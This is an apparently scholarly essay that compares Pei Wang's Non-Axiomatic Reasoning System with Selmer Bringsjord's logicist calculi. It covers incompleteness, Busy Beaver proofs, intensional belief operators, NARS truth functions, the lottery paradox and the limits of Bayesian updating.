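NARS runs on an ordinary computer, so the limits on computer programs apply to it. The best-known limit, the halting problem, is that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. NARS therefore cannot answer every such question correctly and also indicate when its answer is final.

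A kind of incompleteness also applies to NARS. If another program supplies everything NARS receives, including any random numbers, then running the two together can list every sentence of arithmetic that NARS ever reports with a frequency of 1 and a confidence above 0.99. No program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing some falsehoods, so NARS must miss some truths or report some falsehoods. It may do both, whereas PA, if its axioms are true, only misses truths.

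Wang acknowledges much of this drawback. He writes that there are many statements an open system cannot decide, and that working without an algorithm is a "weaker" way to solve problems, because the system may miss the best answer or find none. He recommends it only when no algorithmic solution is available. The results are also less dependable for the people who use them. They can rely on a theorem of PA as firmly as on the axioms, whereas NARS may later withdraw a belief that it held with high confidence.

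NARS can hold a graded belief that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, since Gödel's second theorem does not prevent a reasoner from having evidence for this. It could count mathematicians' failure to find a contradiction over many decades as evidence, and infer that PA's Gödel sentence is probably true. Wang similarly argues that an open system may be able to settle the Gödel sentence of an arithmetical subsystem by reasoning about that subsystem from outside. Bringsjord's inductive calculus also has graded beliefs, so this advantage is not unique to NARS.

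### The logicist response

A logicist agent that reasons from Peano arithmetic cannot avoid incompleteness. Logicists can respond that Gödel's and Church's theorems rule out a single method that works in every case, but still allow success in particular cases.

In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how many steps a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can run on a blank tape before it halts. The maximum is S(n), the "busy beaver" value. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem for these machines. It could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps, and a machine that had not halted by then never would.

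Some individual Busy Beaver values can still be proved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870, the first new value in more than 40 years. In 1990, Marxen and Buntrock had published a five-state machine that halts after that many steps, so it remained to show that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. The proof enumerates 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one halts. The researchers wrote it in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs.

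Induction can show that some of these machines never halt. In *Hypercomputing Minds*, Hertel (2020) describes a machine that, after two steps, is in its third state just to the right of a block of two 1s. Whenever it is in that state beside a block of 2n 1s on an otherwise blank tape, it later returns to the same state beside a block of 2n + 2, so it runs forever. Hertel used automated proofs of this kind to settle 1,468,620 of the 1,676,482 machines that earlier methods had left undecided.

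A consistent axiom system can prove only finitely many values of S, since otherwise a search through its proofs would solve the halting problem. A logicist can move to a stronger system, as mathematicians do when they go beyond PA to prove Goodstein's theorem. But no program can choose the right new axioms in every case, and a stronger system carries a greater risk of inconsistency. An agent that adopted new axioms because they had worked well so far would be reasoning from evidence, much as Wang recommends.

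### Bringsjord on minds and machines

Bringsjord spends considerable time building ever-smarter machines but claims to have deduced that the human mind "will forever be superior" to them, according to Aarhus University's speaker biography, *Selmer Bringsjord*.

Bringsjord does not rely on Lucas or Penrose. In *A Refutation of Penrose's Godelian Case Against Artificial Intelligence* (2000), he argues that Penrose's 1994 case has many technical faults and at best commits a known fallacy, such as assuming what it sets out to prove. He considers Penrose's later attempt to repair it another failure.

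Bringsjord, Kellett and colleagues (2006) offer a replacement in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds*. Hypercomputation means computing functions that no Turing machine can compute. Their example is Σ(n), the largest number of 1s that an n-state machine can leave on its tape when it halts. This function is uncomputable for the same reason as S(n). In Hertel's statement of the main premise, a human mind that can compute Σ(n) can eventually compute Σ(n + 1). People know that Σ(1) is 1, so by induction they could compute every value, which no Turing machine can do. Bringsjord and colleagues call the argument "formidable, not conclusive".

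The argument depends almost entirely on that premise. Hertel presented his progress on five-state machines as a little evidence for it, and Blanchard and colleagues have since determined S(5). But an ordinary computer can check their whole proof, so the result isn't evidence of hypercomputation. Success with five states also doesn't show that people would succeed with six, let alone with every number. If minds are Turing machines, we would expect people to find the first few values and eventually get stuck.

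Bringsjord gave other evidence in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* (2009). René Descartes had predicted that no machine would use language as people do or act sensibly in all the events of life, and Bringsjord noted that the prediction still held. That evidence is much weaker now that language models can converse on almost any subject. Bringsjord also pointed out that mathematicians reason about functions that Turing machines cannot compute. However, reasoning about a function is different from computing it, and the Coq proof also establishes a fact about an uncomputable function.

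The same paper classifies "trial-and-error machines", which Mark Gold and Putnam described in 1965, as hypercomputers. Such a machine may change its answer finitely many times, and only its last answer counts. The program that gradually completes PA works this way, and it could run on a laptop apart from its need for unlimited memory. Hypercomputation in this weak sense does not separate minds from machines. For Bringsjord's argument to work, people must be able to recognise when an answer is final, which no program can do in every case.

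Bringsjord's view of minds is consistent with his engineering, because machines can reason usefully without equalling people, and checking a proof requires only ordinary computation. But there is a tension between the two. Bringsjord and colleagues write that formal deductive logic captures "essentially all of what is known in mathematics and physics", including the proofs. Given unlimited time, a program that lists all the proofs in a formal system would find every theorem of that system. Any permanent human superiority in mathematics must therefore lie in recognising new axioms as true, and in the group's systems the designers supply the axioms. In 2009 Bringsjord suggested that researchers in general AI might look for new formalisms to meet the challenge, but ShadowProver is an ordinary program.

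In a defence of AI written for a planned debate book with Bringsjord as his opponent, Rapaport holds that only a mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is uncomputable, and that no such proof has won general acceptance. Wang also sees no barrier that stops machines but not people. He thinks available knowledge and resources limit what NARS can do, just as they limit a human mind.

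## How each approach represents meaning

Bringsjord's RAIR Lab and Wang both think mathematical logic captures too little of what words mean, because it is purely extensional. The extension of a name is the thing it refers to, the extension of a predicate is the set of things it is true of, and the extension of a sentence is its truth value. In an extensional logic, only the extensions of a sentence's parts affect whether the whole is true. The RAIR Lab gives the example of φ → ψ, which is true whenever φ is false, whatever ψ is.

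Extension is enough for most mathematics. "3 + 2" and "2 + 3" differ in meaning but have the same extension, so a mathematician can swap them anywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* points out that the swap can fail after the words "it is known that", because a small child may not know that 3 + 2 = 2 + 3.

Both camps want a logic that is "intensional" as well, but they mean different things by the word. In *Logic and Intensionality*, Imaguire distinguishes an old metaphysical sense, which contrasts particular instances with universals, from a contemporary sense, which concerns substituting one expression for another. Bringsjord's group uses the contemporary sense. Wang's sense is close to the old one, since he contrasts a term's instances with its properties.

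### The morning star and the evening star

"The morning star" and "the evening star" are both names for Venus. Suppose Alice has seen Venus at dawn and at dusk without realising that it was the same planet both times. If m and e stand for the two names, she believes that m = m but not that m = e.

A programmer might try to treat "believes" as an ordinary first-order predicate. Such a predicate applies only to terms, not to sentences, so the programmer also needs a term, same(x, y), that stands for the claim that x and y are the same thing. The facts are then:

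1. m = e
2. Believes(alice, same(m, m))
3. ¬Believes(alice, same(m, e))

First-order logic lets us replace any name with another name for the same thing. If we use line 1 to replace the second m in line 2 with e, we get Believes(alice, same(m, e)), which contradicts line 3. Three true statements have produced a contradiction, from which every formula follows.

DCEC, the deductive calculus of Bringsjord's group, has a belief operator that applies directly to a formula. The last two facts become **B**(alice, t, m = m) and ¬**B**(alice, t, m = e), and the fact that m = e no longer allows e to replace m inside the operator. The calculus can still deduce new beliefs for Alice, but only from her existing beliefs. If she believes that the morning star is a planet and then learns that m = e, the calculus correctly derives that she believes the evening star is a planet.

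Sometimes we do want to swap one name for another name of the same object when reporting a belief. If Alice points at Venus at dawn and calls it a planet, we might say of the evening star that she believes it to be a planet, even though she would not put it that way. We can express this by placing a quantifier outside the belief operator **B**: ∃x (x = e ∧ **B**(alice, t, Planet(x))), where e is the evening star.

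Operators also avoid a paradox that Richard Montague published in 1963. Suppose that a system containing Robinson's Q has a predicate Know, which applies to the code numbers of sentences as Gödel's Prov does. Suppose also that whatever is known is true, and that whatever the system proves is known. Gödel's method gives a sentence G that is equivalent to ¬Know(⌜G⌝). If G were known, it would be true, and so not known. Therefore G is not known. Since this is equivalent to G, the system has proved G. But then G is known, which is a contradiction. The construction needs a predicate of code numbers, and an operator that applies directly to formulas does not provide one.

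### Instances and properties as evidence

In NAL, the extension of a term is the set of terms below it, and its intension is the set of terms above it. Wang (1994), in *From Inheritance Relation to Non-Axiomatic Logic*, argues that an extensional logic cannot properly handle typical and borderline cases, where something has all or only some of the properties of a category. NAL therefore counts both instances and properties as evidence. Writing E for extension and I for intension, the evidence for S → P is:

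w⁺ = |E(S) ∩ E(P)| + |I(P) ∩ I(S)|

w = |E(S)| + |I(P)|

The vertical bars mean "the number of terms in", and ∩ means the terms that two sets share. So the system counts how many instances of S are also instances of P, and how many properties of P are also properties of S.

For example, a system assessing the statement pet → dog might have data on only three kinds of pet, all of them dogs.

| Evidence to check | Terms | Shared |
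|---|---|---|
| Extension of "pet" | pet, poodle, beagle, terrier | poodle, beagle, terrier |
| Intension of "dog" | dog, animal, living thing, mammal, barker | animal, living thing |

"Pet" and "dog" appear in the lists because every term belongs to its own extension and intension. The two terms share three of the four instances and two of the five properties, so w⁺ = 5 and w = 9. The frequency is 5/9, or about 0.56, and with k = 1 the confidence is 9/10.

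The instances alone would give a frequency of 3/4, and the properties alone would give 2/5. Wang (2012), in a draft of *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, explains that he combines the two kinds of evidence deliberately because people routinely use one to judge the other, as when they judge how probable something is by how typical it seems, which they often do. Someone who only wants to know what share of pets are dogs needs the instances alone. NARS can separate the two kinds of evidence by using variables, according to *Symbol and Formal Model*, a set of Temple University course notes.

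Wang uses the count to explain what a truth value means, not to calculate one. In practice, a user or sensor supplies truth values for the system's input, and the inference rules calculate the rest.

Wang's "intension" also differs from the philosophers' version. Philosophers use "the morning star" and "the evening star", which both refer to Venus, to show that two expressions can have the same extension but different intensions. In Inheritance Logic, the idealised logic behind NAL, this is impossible. If S and P have the same extension, then S, which belongs to its own extension, also belongs to P's, so S → P, and likewise P → S. Because inheritance is transitive, everything above one term is also above the other, so their intensions are the same. NARS works with incomplete evidence, so it can learn different things about the morning star and the evening star. The two terms then differ because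 of what NARS has learned about each, and no special rule keeps them different.

### Does the count depend on how we divide up properties?

Suppose a user replaces the property "mammal" with three narrower ones: "warm-blooded thing", "hairy thing" and "milk producer". The intension of "dog" grows from five terms to seven, and "pet" still shares only two of them. The frequency of pet → dog falls from 5/9 to 5/11, or about 0.45, and the confidence rises slightly to 0.92, even though nothing about pets or dogs has changed.

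The same happens with instances. If the user instead replaces "poodle" with "toy poodle", "miniature poodle" and "standard poodle", the frequency rises to 7/11, or about 0.64. Funakoshi (2022), in *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic*, raises a related problem with NAL's treatment of named individuals as terms with no more specific terms under them. A piece of music has a name, but it also has arrangements, which have performances, which have recordings, so it is not obvious where to stop dividing.

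In the 1960s, Satosi Watanabe proved that if every possible combination of a finite list of properties counts equally, any two different things share exactly as many properties as any other two. By this measure, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Any useful measure of similarity must therefore favour some properties over others.

NAL favours some terms over others, because it counts only those that occur in the system's experience. Its induction rule could also produce spurious evidence from definitions. A barking mammal is by definition both a barker and a mammal, and the rule could treat that as a reason to think that barkers are mammals. In the draft textbook, Wang prevents this by not allowing induction and abduction to use statements that are true by definition.

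These restrictions make the count definite, but whoever describes dogs to the system still influences how much pets seem like dogs. Wang accepts that systems with different experiences will assign different truth values. That is reasonable when one system has seen more dogs than another, but less reasonable when both have received the same facts in different words.

Funakoshi proposes giving each term an embedding, a position in a continuous space that a program learns from data, so that terms with similar meanings lie close together. "Mammal" and "milk producer" would then no longer look like unrelated properties. Funakoshi presents this as a theory, without quantitative tests.

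### Two kinds of evidence in Wason's task

*Wason's Cards* (Wang, 2001) uses Wason's selection task to compare what counts as evidence in NARS and in traditional logic. The table shows how each treats the four cards, given the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

| Card | Could it refute the rule? | Evidence for or against the rule in NAL |
|---|---|---|
| E | Yes, with an odd number | Positive if the number is even, negative if it is odd |
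| K | No | None |
| 4 | No | Positive if the letter is a vowel, otherwise none |
| 7 | Yes, with a vowel | Negative if the letter is a vowel, otherwise none |

In NAL, a consonant behind the 7 is not evidence for or against the rule, although it supports the contrapositive, "if a card has an odd number, it has a consonant".

Someone who only wants to know whether the rule is true should turn over E and 7. Finding the rule's frequency also requires turning over 4, because the frequency depends on how many cards have a vowel and how many of those have an even number.

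In practice, most people leave out the 7. According to Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater's *Rational Analysis of the Selection Task* (1994), as few as 4% choose exactly the two cards that could refute the rule. They suggest that people look for the cards likely to be most informative. If vowels and even numbers are both rare, a 7 will almost certainly have a consonant behind it, so turning it over is unlikely to reveal much. This is a better explanation than NAL's of why people leave out the 7.

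Both explanations work best if people treat the cards as a sample from a larger pack. But Stenning and van Lambalgen describe Wason's original rule as applying only to the four cards shown. In that case, turning over E and 7 is enough to determine whether the rule is true, and finding a vowel behind the 4 gives no further evidence.

People's choices also depend on what the rule is about. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes a 1971 experiment in which Wason and Diana Shapiro used the rule "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car". People were much more likely to check the card showing a different means of transport, which corresponds to the 7. The two versions have the same logical form, so neither first-order logic nor NAL's way of counting evidence explains the improvement by itself. The task illustrates the difference between the two notions of evidence well, but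 it does not show that people reason by either.

### Can NARS represent other people's beliefs?

NARS has no built-in operators for knowledge or belief, but it can treat a whole statement as a term. In slightly simplified notation, Wang's draft represents "John knows that the Earth is round" as:

(John × (Earth → round)) → know

The × sign pairs John with the statement, and the formula classifies the pair as a case of knowing. NARS can nest beliefs to any depth without special operators, because the whole formula can itself be a term. For example, it can represent Mary's belief that John knows the statement.

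DCEC comes with rules about mental states, such as the rule that a person who perceives something knows it. Reasoning about beliefs is harder for NARS, which has to learn what "know" and "believe" imply, as it would for any other relation. Wang makes a partial exception for the system's own mental states, which he connects to internal operations for self-monitoring. One advantage of learning is that NARS could discover that people sometimes misperceive things, which DCEC's rules for perception do not allow for. But a newly built NARS system would know very little about minds.

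NARS also does not strictly prevent substitution. Wang writes that the ordinary inference rules apply to statements about beliefs. One of these rules, analogy, lets NARS replace a term with a similar one. Suppose NARS judges "the morning star is a planet" and "the evening star is a planet" to be similar statements. If it knows that Alice believes the first, it can conclude that she believes the second. This conclusion may be false, but NARS can revise it, and Alice's denial would count as evidence against it. The mistake that produced a contradiction in first-order logic would produce only a doubtful belief in NARS.

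DCEC's treatment is better when a person's exact words matter, as they might in a contract or a police interview. In everyday conversation, NARS's inference would often be right, since most people who know a thing by two names know that both names refer to the same thing.

### Do logicist agents believe too much?

DCEC's rules imply that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, an assumption called logical omniscience. Bringsjord and colleagues include a matching rule for belief, which has odder results because beliefs, unlike knowledge, can contradict one another.

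Suppose Alice believes that the morning star is a planet and that the evening star is not. An astronomer then convinces her that they are the same thing. Under the rule for belief, she never loses a belief, so she keeps both old ones, which together contradict the new one. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so Alice now believes every statement, including that zero equals one.

The damage is limited to Alice's beliefs, because DCEC has no rule that what an agent believes is true. But an agent can no longer use the calculus to predict what she will do. A real person would give up one of the old beliefs. The group's inductive calculus allows agents to revise their beliefs, so this is a problem for the deductive calculus, not for the whole logicist programme.

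Logical omniscience also undoes part of what the operators achieve. They distinguish the two names for Venus because it took astronomy to discover that the names refer to one planet. But 3 + 2 = 2 + 3 follows from the axioms of PA, so an agent that knows those axioms must know the equation. Similarly, an agent that believes Wason's rule about vowels must also believe its contrapositive, though the small share of people who turn over the 7 suggests that many do not make that connection.

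A designer can use the operators without assuming that agents know whatever they can prove. The RAIR Lab describes this rule as one that a designer might want to include. Leaving it out completely would go too far, because if Alice knows that her keys are in the car and that the car is in the garage, we expect her to know that her keys are in the garage.

A designer could instead limit deductions to a few steps. ShadowProver's time limit has a somewhat similar effect, but the number of steps it allows depends on how fast the computer is. On a faster computer, the system would attribute more knowledge to Alice, although she had not changed.

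### Intensional first-order logic for robots

Zoran Majkić's *Intensional FOL over Belnap's Billatice for Strong-AI Robotics* (2025) presents a third treatment, which makes knowledge a predicate but applies it to meanings. It adds to first-order logic an abstraction operator that turns a sentence φ into a term, ⟨φ⟩, that names the proposition φ expresses. A robot can then represent "I know that I see blue" as Know(I, ⟨See(I, blue)⟩), where "I" names the robot's main control program.

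The logic interprets a sentence in two stages. A fixed mapping assigns the sentence a proposition, and a second mapping, which changes as the robot gains experience, gives the proposition a truth value. Two propositions can therefore have the same truth value and still be different objects, so knowing one does not imply knowing the other. In the earlier first-order attempt, same(m, m) and same(m, e) had to name the same object because m and e did.

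How finely this separates meanings depends on what a proposition is. Majkić describes two traditions. One identifies an expression's meaning with how its extension varies across possible worlds. "This triangle is equilateral" and "this triangle is equiangular" are true in exactly the same worlds, so they have the same meaning on that account. The other, which Majkić traces to Leibniz and Russell, builds complex meanings out of simple ones. It can distinguish the two sentences because one is about sides and the other about angles.

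*Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Many-sorted Intensional FOL* (Majkić, 2026) uses this distinction to address logical omniscience. A robot can know that a triangle is equilateral without knowing that it is equiangular, because it has to infer one proposition from the other. The robot's explicit knowledge consists of its experiences and the deductions it has carried out.

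The logic has four truth values: true, false, unknown and inconsistent. A robot can register conflicting reports about a cube without concluding that every statement is true, and Majkić also intends the extra values to deal with paradoxes of self-reference. Facts that the robot has not learned count as unknown, whereas Inheritance Logic treats them as false. In the earlier example, "mammal" counted as evidence against pet → dog only because nobody had told the system that pets are mammals.

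However, Majkić keeps an axiom under which a robot that knows A, and knows that A implies B, also knows B. If the axiom describes what the robot knows at every moment, much of the original problem returns, because a robot that knew the relevant implications would instantly know everything they led to. Majkić describes reasoning as a finite, step-by-step process, which suggests a weaker reading in which the axiom only permits the robot to infer B. The robot is then not omniscient, but it needs some way to choose which of the many permitted inferences to make.

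## How each approach reasons under uncertainty

A reasoner that grades its beliefs needs a way to work out a conclusion's grade from those of its premises. NARS does this with formulas called truth functions. IDCEC, the inductive calculus of Bringsjord's group, puts beliefs on an eleven-step scale and gives a conclusion the level of its weakest premise. Both methods fail on some simple problems that probability theory handles.

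### The truth functions of NARS

Suppose NARS assigns "birds fly" a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9, written (0.9, 0.9). With the constant k set to 1, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to nine units of evidence, of which 8.1 are positive. Amounts of evidence need not be whole numbers, because indirect evidence can count for less than a full observation.

The table gives the four main truth functions. The first premise has the value (f₁, c₁) and the second has (f₂, c₂). In the revision row, w = kc/(1 − c) converts confidence back to an amount of evidence.

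| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | S → P, and S → P from separate evidence | S → P | (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂) / (w₁ + w₂) | (w₁ + w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + k) |
| Deduction | M → P, S → M | S → P | f₁f₂ | f₁f₂c₁c₂ |
| Induction | M → P, M → S | S → P | f₁ | f₂c₁c₂ / (f₂c₁c₂ + k) |
| Abduction | P → M, S → M | S → P | f₂ | f₁c₁c₂ / (f₁c₁c₂ + k) |

Revision pools evidence. If NARS sees a bird that cannot fly, it has one unit of negative evidence, with the value (0, 0.5). Added to the nine units it already had, this makes 8.1 positive units out of 10. The revised belief has a frequency of 0.81 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. The confidence has gone up although the two premises disagree, and Wang, Li and Hammer (2018) note in *Self in NARS, an AGI System* that revision always raises it.

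Deduction combines "penguins are birds" at (1.0, 0.9) with the original "birds fly" at (0.9, 0.9) to conclude "penguins fly". The conclusion has a frequency of 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 and a confidence of 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Multiplication acts as a graded "and". The frequencies also affect the confidence, because a false premise gives the conclusion no support. Penguins are not fish, so the fact that fish have gills is not evidence that penguins do or don't have them, and the formula correctly gives "penguins have gills" a confidence of zero.

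"Penguins fly" is false, but NARS can revise the belief quickly because its confidence of 0.729 corresponds to only about 2.7 units of evidence. After one observation of a penguin failing to fly, the belief's frequency is about 0.66 and its confidence about 0.79. After ten such observations, the frequency is about 0.19 and the confidence about 0.93.

Induction and abduction give weaker conclusions. If robins fly and robins are birds, both at (1.0, 0.9), induction gives "birds fly" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. Robins count as evidence about birds only to the extent that they are birds, so the formula includes f₂. In abduction, a shared property counts as evidence only to the extent that P has it. Since each inference counts as at most one piece of evidence, NARS needs its revision rule to combine many weak beliefs into strong ones.

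### Counting evidence only once

Revision is safe only when the two premises rest on different evidence. If NARS revised a (0.9, 0.9) judgment with a copy of that judgment, it would count nine units of evidence as eighteen and raise the confidence to about 0.95. Ten copies would raise it to 0.99. A system that derived the same conclusion by several routes from the same evidence could become nearly certain without learning anything.

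Wang and colleagues therefore allow revision only when the evidence behind the two beliefs does not overlap. If the evidence overlaps, NARS applies a choice rule, which keeps the belief with more positive and less negative evidence and prefers simpler candidates. This is cautious but wastes evidence. If one belief rests on reports 1 to 9 and another on reports 9 to 17, the choice rule uses only nine of the seventeen reports.

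The check also covers only what the system can trace. If two newspapers print the same agency's story and NARS receives the two copies as separate inputs, it will count the story twice, a mistake people also make.

### Cognitive likelihood

Bringsjord's group avoids numbers of this kind. *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (Giancola, 2023) describes a driver whose light has just turned green and who sees a car accelerating towards the crossing against a red light. The driver thinks it highly likely that the car will run the light, and waits. Hardly anyone in that position works out how often accelerating cars have stopped in the past.

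The scale of cognitive likelihood has these levels:

| Level | Meaning | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | certain | −5 | certainly not |
| 4 | evident | −4 | evidently not |
| 3 | overwhelmingly likely | −3 | overwhelmingly unlikely |
| 2 | likely | −2 | unlikely |
| 1 | more likely than not | −1 | more unlikely than not |
| 0 | counterbalanced | | |

The positive half comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who ranked beliefs by whether it is more reasonable to hold them, to hold the opposite or to withhold judgment. Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) defines it exactly enough for a program to use. It compares two statements by their probabilities when both have one. Otherwise, it compares how easily the agent can prove each statement, or how much the agent would have to change its other beliefs to prove it.

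A murder case illustrates the last method. The detective knows that either Alice or Bob is the killer, that the killer owned the gun at the time, and that Alice had owned it earlier. To conclude that Alice is guilty, the detective only has to assume that she kept the gun. Blaming Bob requires assuming a bigger change, that the gun somehow passed to him. The detective therefore has some presumption against Alice (level 2). If the detective becomes certain that the gun never changed hands, Alice's guilt is beyond reasonable doubt (level 3 or higher).

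IDCEC attaches these levels to its belief operator, so **B**³(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at level 3 at time t. Bringsjord and colleagues print four rules for graded belief:

- **Testimony:** if someone tells the agent that φ, the agent believes φ at level 1.
- **Perception:** if the agent perceives that φ, it believes φ at level 4.
- **Persistence:** the agent keeps a belief at the same level over time unless it can prove that it no longer holds that belief.
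- **Weakest link:** if φ follows from a consistent set of beliefs, the agent believes φ at the lowest level in the set.

Level 5 is for mathematics. Perception gives level 4, down from level 5 in the 2017 system, which is an improvement because people misperceive things. If Alice tells a robot that she sees a blue cube where the robot sees an orange sphere, the robot favors its own perception, at level 4, over her report, at level 1.

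An earlier version of the group's idea that stronger arguments defeat weaker ones appeared in OSCAR, a program by the philosopher John Pollock. OSCAR gave statements strengths from 0 to 1 but did not treat these as probabilities. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) admire OSCAR but object that it had no explicit rules for its inductive steps, so a machine could not check them.

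### Ranking two arguments about Monty Hall

ShadowAdjudicator is the group's automated reasoner for IDCEC and works with ShadowProver. One of its case studies is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant who has picked one of three doors should switch after the host opens a losing door.

The argument for switching is a proof by cases. For each place where the prize could be, the program tries to prove that switching wins and that staying wins. Three of the six attempts succeed, two for switching and one for staying. Bringsjord and colleagues assign the conclusion level 4. The counting is mathematics, but the agent also relies on having perceived the game correctly, which is the least certain part of the argument.

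The argument for staying is that once the host opens Door 3, two doors are left, so each has an even chance. People usually assert that the chances are even without giving a reason. The best support the researchers can find is that many people say so, which is testimony, at level 1, so the argument for switching wins.

The ranking is right, but it depends mostly on a decision the researchers made before the program compared any levels, which was to treat the faulty step as testimony. People who make the mistake think they are applying a rule to facts they can see, not repeating a rumour. The rule is that the remaining possibilities are equally likely. If the researchers had written the step as that rule, the argument for staying would also have reached level 4, and the two arguments would have tied. The argument for staying is wrong because it ignores what the host knows, and comparing levels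 does not reveal that.

The case study shows one strength of the calculus. When the puzzle became famous, many mathematicians insisted on staying, and under the testimony rule a thousand of them would still produce only level 1. NARS could pool their letters as a thousand pieces of evidence and reach a confidence of 0.999 in the wrong answer, because it could not detect that they had all made the same mistake. The calculus does worse than NARS when witnesses are independent. If a thousand people who have never met report the same earthquake, we should be almost sure that it happened, but none of the four rules lets their reports add up.

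A belief's level also differs from the chance of winning. It is evident that switching wins two times in three, but the belief "I will win if I switch" is only likely.

### A lottery with a thousand tickets

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, an agent believes of each ticket that it will lose. The chance of that is 0.999, so level 3, "overwhelmingly likely", seems suitable. The agent also believes at level 4 or 5 that one ticket will win.

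The beliefs that tickets 1 to 999 will lose, together with the belief that one ticket will win, imply that ticket 1,000 will win. The premises are consistent because they could all be true, so the weakest-link rule applies and the agent believes at level 3 that ticket 1,000 will win, even though the true chance is one in a thousand. The same argument works for every other ticket.

The agent now believes at level 3 both that ticket 1,000 will win and that it will lose. A comparison of strengths cannot settle the matter, because the levels are equal. The requirement of consistency prevents the agent from using the two beliefs together in a single step, but two steps are enough to get around it:

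1. From "ticket 1,000 will win", the agent infers "ticket 1,000 will win or it is raining in Oslo".
2. From that and "ticket 1,000 will lose", it infers "it is raining in Oslo".

Each step uses a consistent set of premises, and the agent ends up overwhelmingly confident about the weather in Oslo. The agent could just as easily prove that Oslo is dry. Two conflicting witnesses would cause the same problem at level 1, which is more worrying because the group designed the calculus to handle conflicting reports.

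The philosopher Henry Kyburg first posed this problem, known as the lottery paradox. Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, describes it as a conflict among three appealing principles: we may believe whatever is probable enough, we may believe the conjunction of any two things we may believe, and we may never believe a contradiction. The weakest-link rule assumes the second principle, so applying it to highly probable premises will lead to the paradox.

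Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discussed the lottery paradox using a lottery with a trillion tickets. They proposed that an agent may combine beliefs only if their levels of certainty differ by at most two. Their agent is certain, at level 5, that some ticket will win, and believes at level 2 that each ticket will lose. By the weakest-link rule, it also believes at level 2 that no ticket will win. Since levels 5 and 2 are three apart, the agent cannot combine the two beliefs to derive a contradiction.

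But the same paper proves that an agent also believes at every lower level whatever it believes at a higher one. The agent that is certain that some ticket will win therefore believes it at level 4 too, which is close enough to level 2 for the beliefs to combine. The agent can reach any conclusion the limit blocks by first weakening a premise.

The rules that the group printed in 2024 have no such limit and rely on the requirement of consistency instead. They are only a selection, and the paper refers readers to Giancola's dissertation for the rest. According to its abstract, which does not mention lotteries, Giancola tested the framework on autonomous driving and Monty Hall. The full calculus may restrict the rule in some way that avoids the problem, but the restriction would have to depend on how many uncertain premises an argument uses, which a minimum does not.

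In probability theory, the chance that a valid argument's conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that its premises are false. If two premises each have a probability of 0.999, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.998. With 999 such premises, this lower bound falls to 0.001. That is the conclusion's exact probability in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, where the premises are that each of 999 tickets will lose and the conclusion is that all 999 will lose.

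Bringsjord and colleagues turn away from probability partly because people rarely use it and usually get it wrong when they do. They cite the "Linda problem", in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. People's difficulty with probability is a good reason to have a machine explain itself in words such as "likely", but a poor reason to have it calculate in those words, because the weakest-link rule leads to a similar mistake by treating a thousand likely claims together as no riskier than one.

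### Independence and the choice of k

NARS does better in the lottery, though not well. To combine two statements with "and", NAL multiplies their frequencies and multiplies their confidences. For "tickets 1 to 999 will all lose", this gives a frequency of 0.999 to the power of 999, or about 0.37, but the correct figure is 0.001. The formula treats each ticket as if it had its own separate draw, so that all of them could lose, whereas in the actual lottery each losing ticket makes the others more likely to win.

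If each of the 999 beliefs has a confidence of 0.99, their conjunction has a confidence of about 0.00004, so NARS in effect reaches no conclusion about it. This is much safer than level 3, but the rules of the lottery are enough to work out the answer.

The inference about penguins also assumes independence. From "penguins are birds" and "birds fly", NARS infers that penguins fly as often as other birds, as if being a penguin made no difference. The premises don't justify this, because even if 90% of birds fly, the share of penguins that fly could be anything from none to all. Because the conclusion has low confidence, later evidence can correct it, and a reasoner that never made such guesses would learn very little about new species. But the formula still builds in an assumption about the world, and it stays the same however much experience the system gains.

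Wang and colleagues call k a "personality parameter" and require it to be at least 1. Some implementations fix it at 1, as in the definition in Johansson and Hammer's (2026) review of experiments with NARS, *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*. If a user enters beliefs as frequencies and confidences, k cancels out of revision and does not appear in deduction.

The value of k does affect the balance between what the system is told and what it generalises for itself. Suppose a user tells NARS something with a confidence of 0.9. With k = 1, nine inductions from perfect premises carry as much weight as the user's statement. With k = 10, it takes ninety. A larger k means that more examples are needed to outweigh an authority, so no value is right everywhere. A system that learns from careful teachers should have a large k, while one that learns from internet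 forums should have a small one.

### Can Bayesian updating revise its own background?

In the Bayesian approach, an agent assigns each statement a probability. When it learns some evidence E, it changes its probability for a hypothesis H from P(H) to P(H | E), the probability of H given E. Wang (2004) argues in *The limitation of Bayesianism* that this leaves out an important kind of learning, which is revising the background knowledge behind the probabilities. E is an explicit condition, a statement to which the agent has already assigned a probability. Every probability also has an implicit condition, the background knowledge the agent used to arrive at it. Updating on E changes the agent's probability for H but not this background knowledge.

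Suppose one clinic reports that a treatment works in 90% of cases and another reports 30%. If the first treated 10 patients and the second 1,000, the pooled success rate is 309 out of 1,010, or about 31%. If the patient numbers were reversed, it would be 903 out of 1,010, or about 89%. An agent that had stored only "0.9" from the first clinic could not tell which pooled rate was right. Wang (1993), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, concludes more generally that a probability distribution alone lacks the information needed for revision, which NARS supplies through a confidence value.

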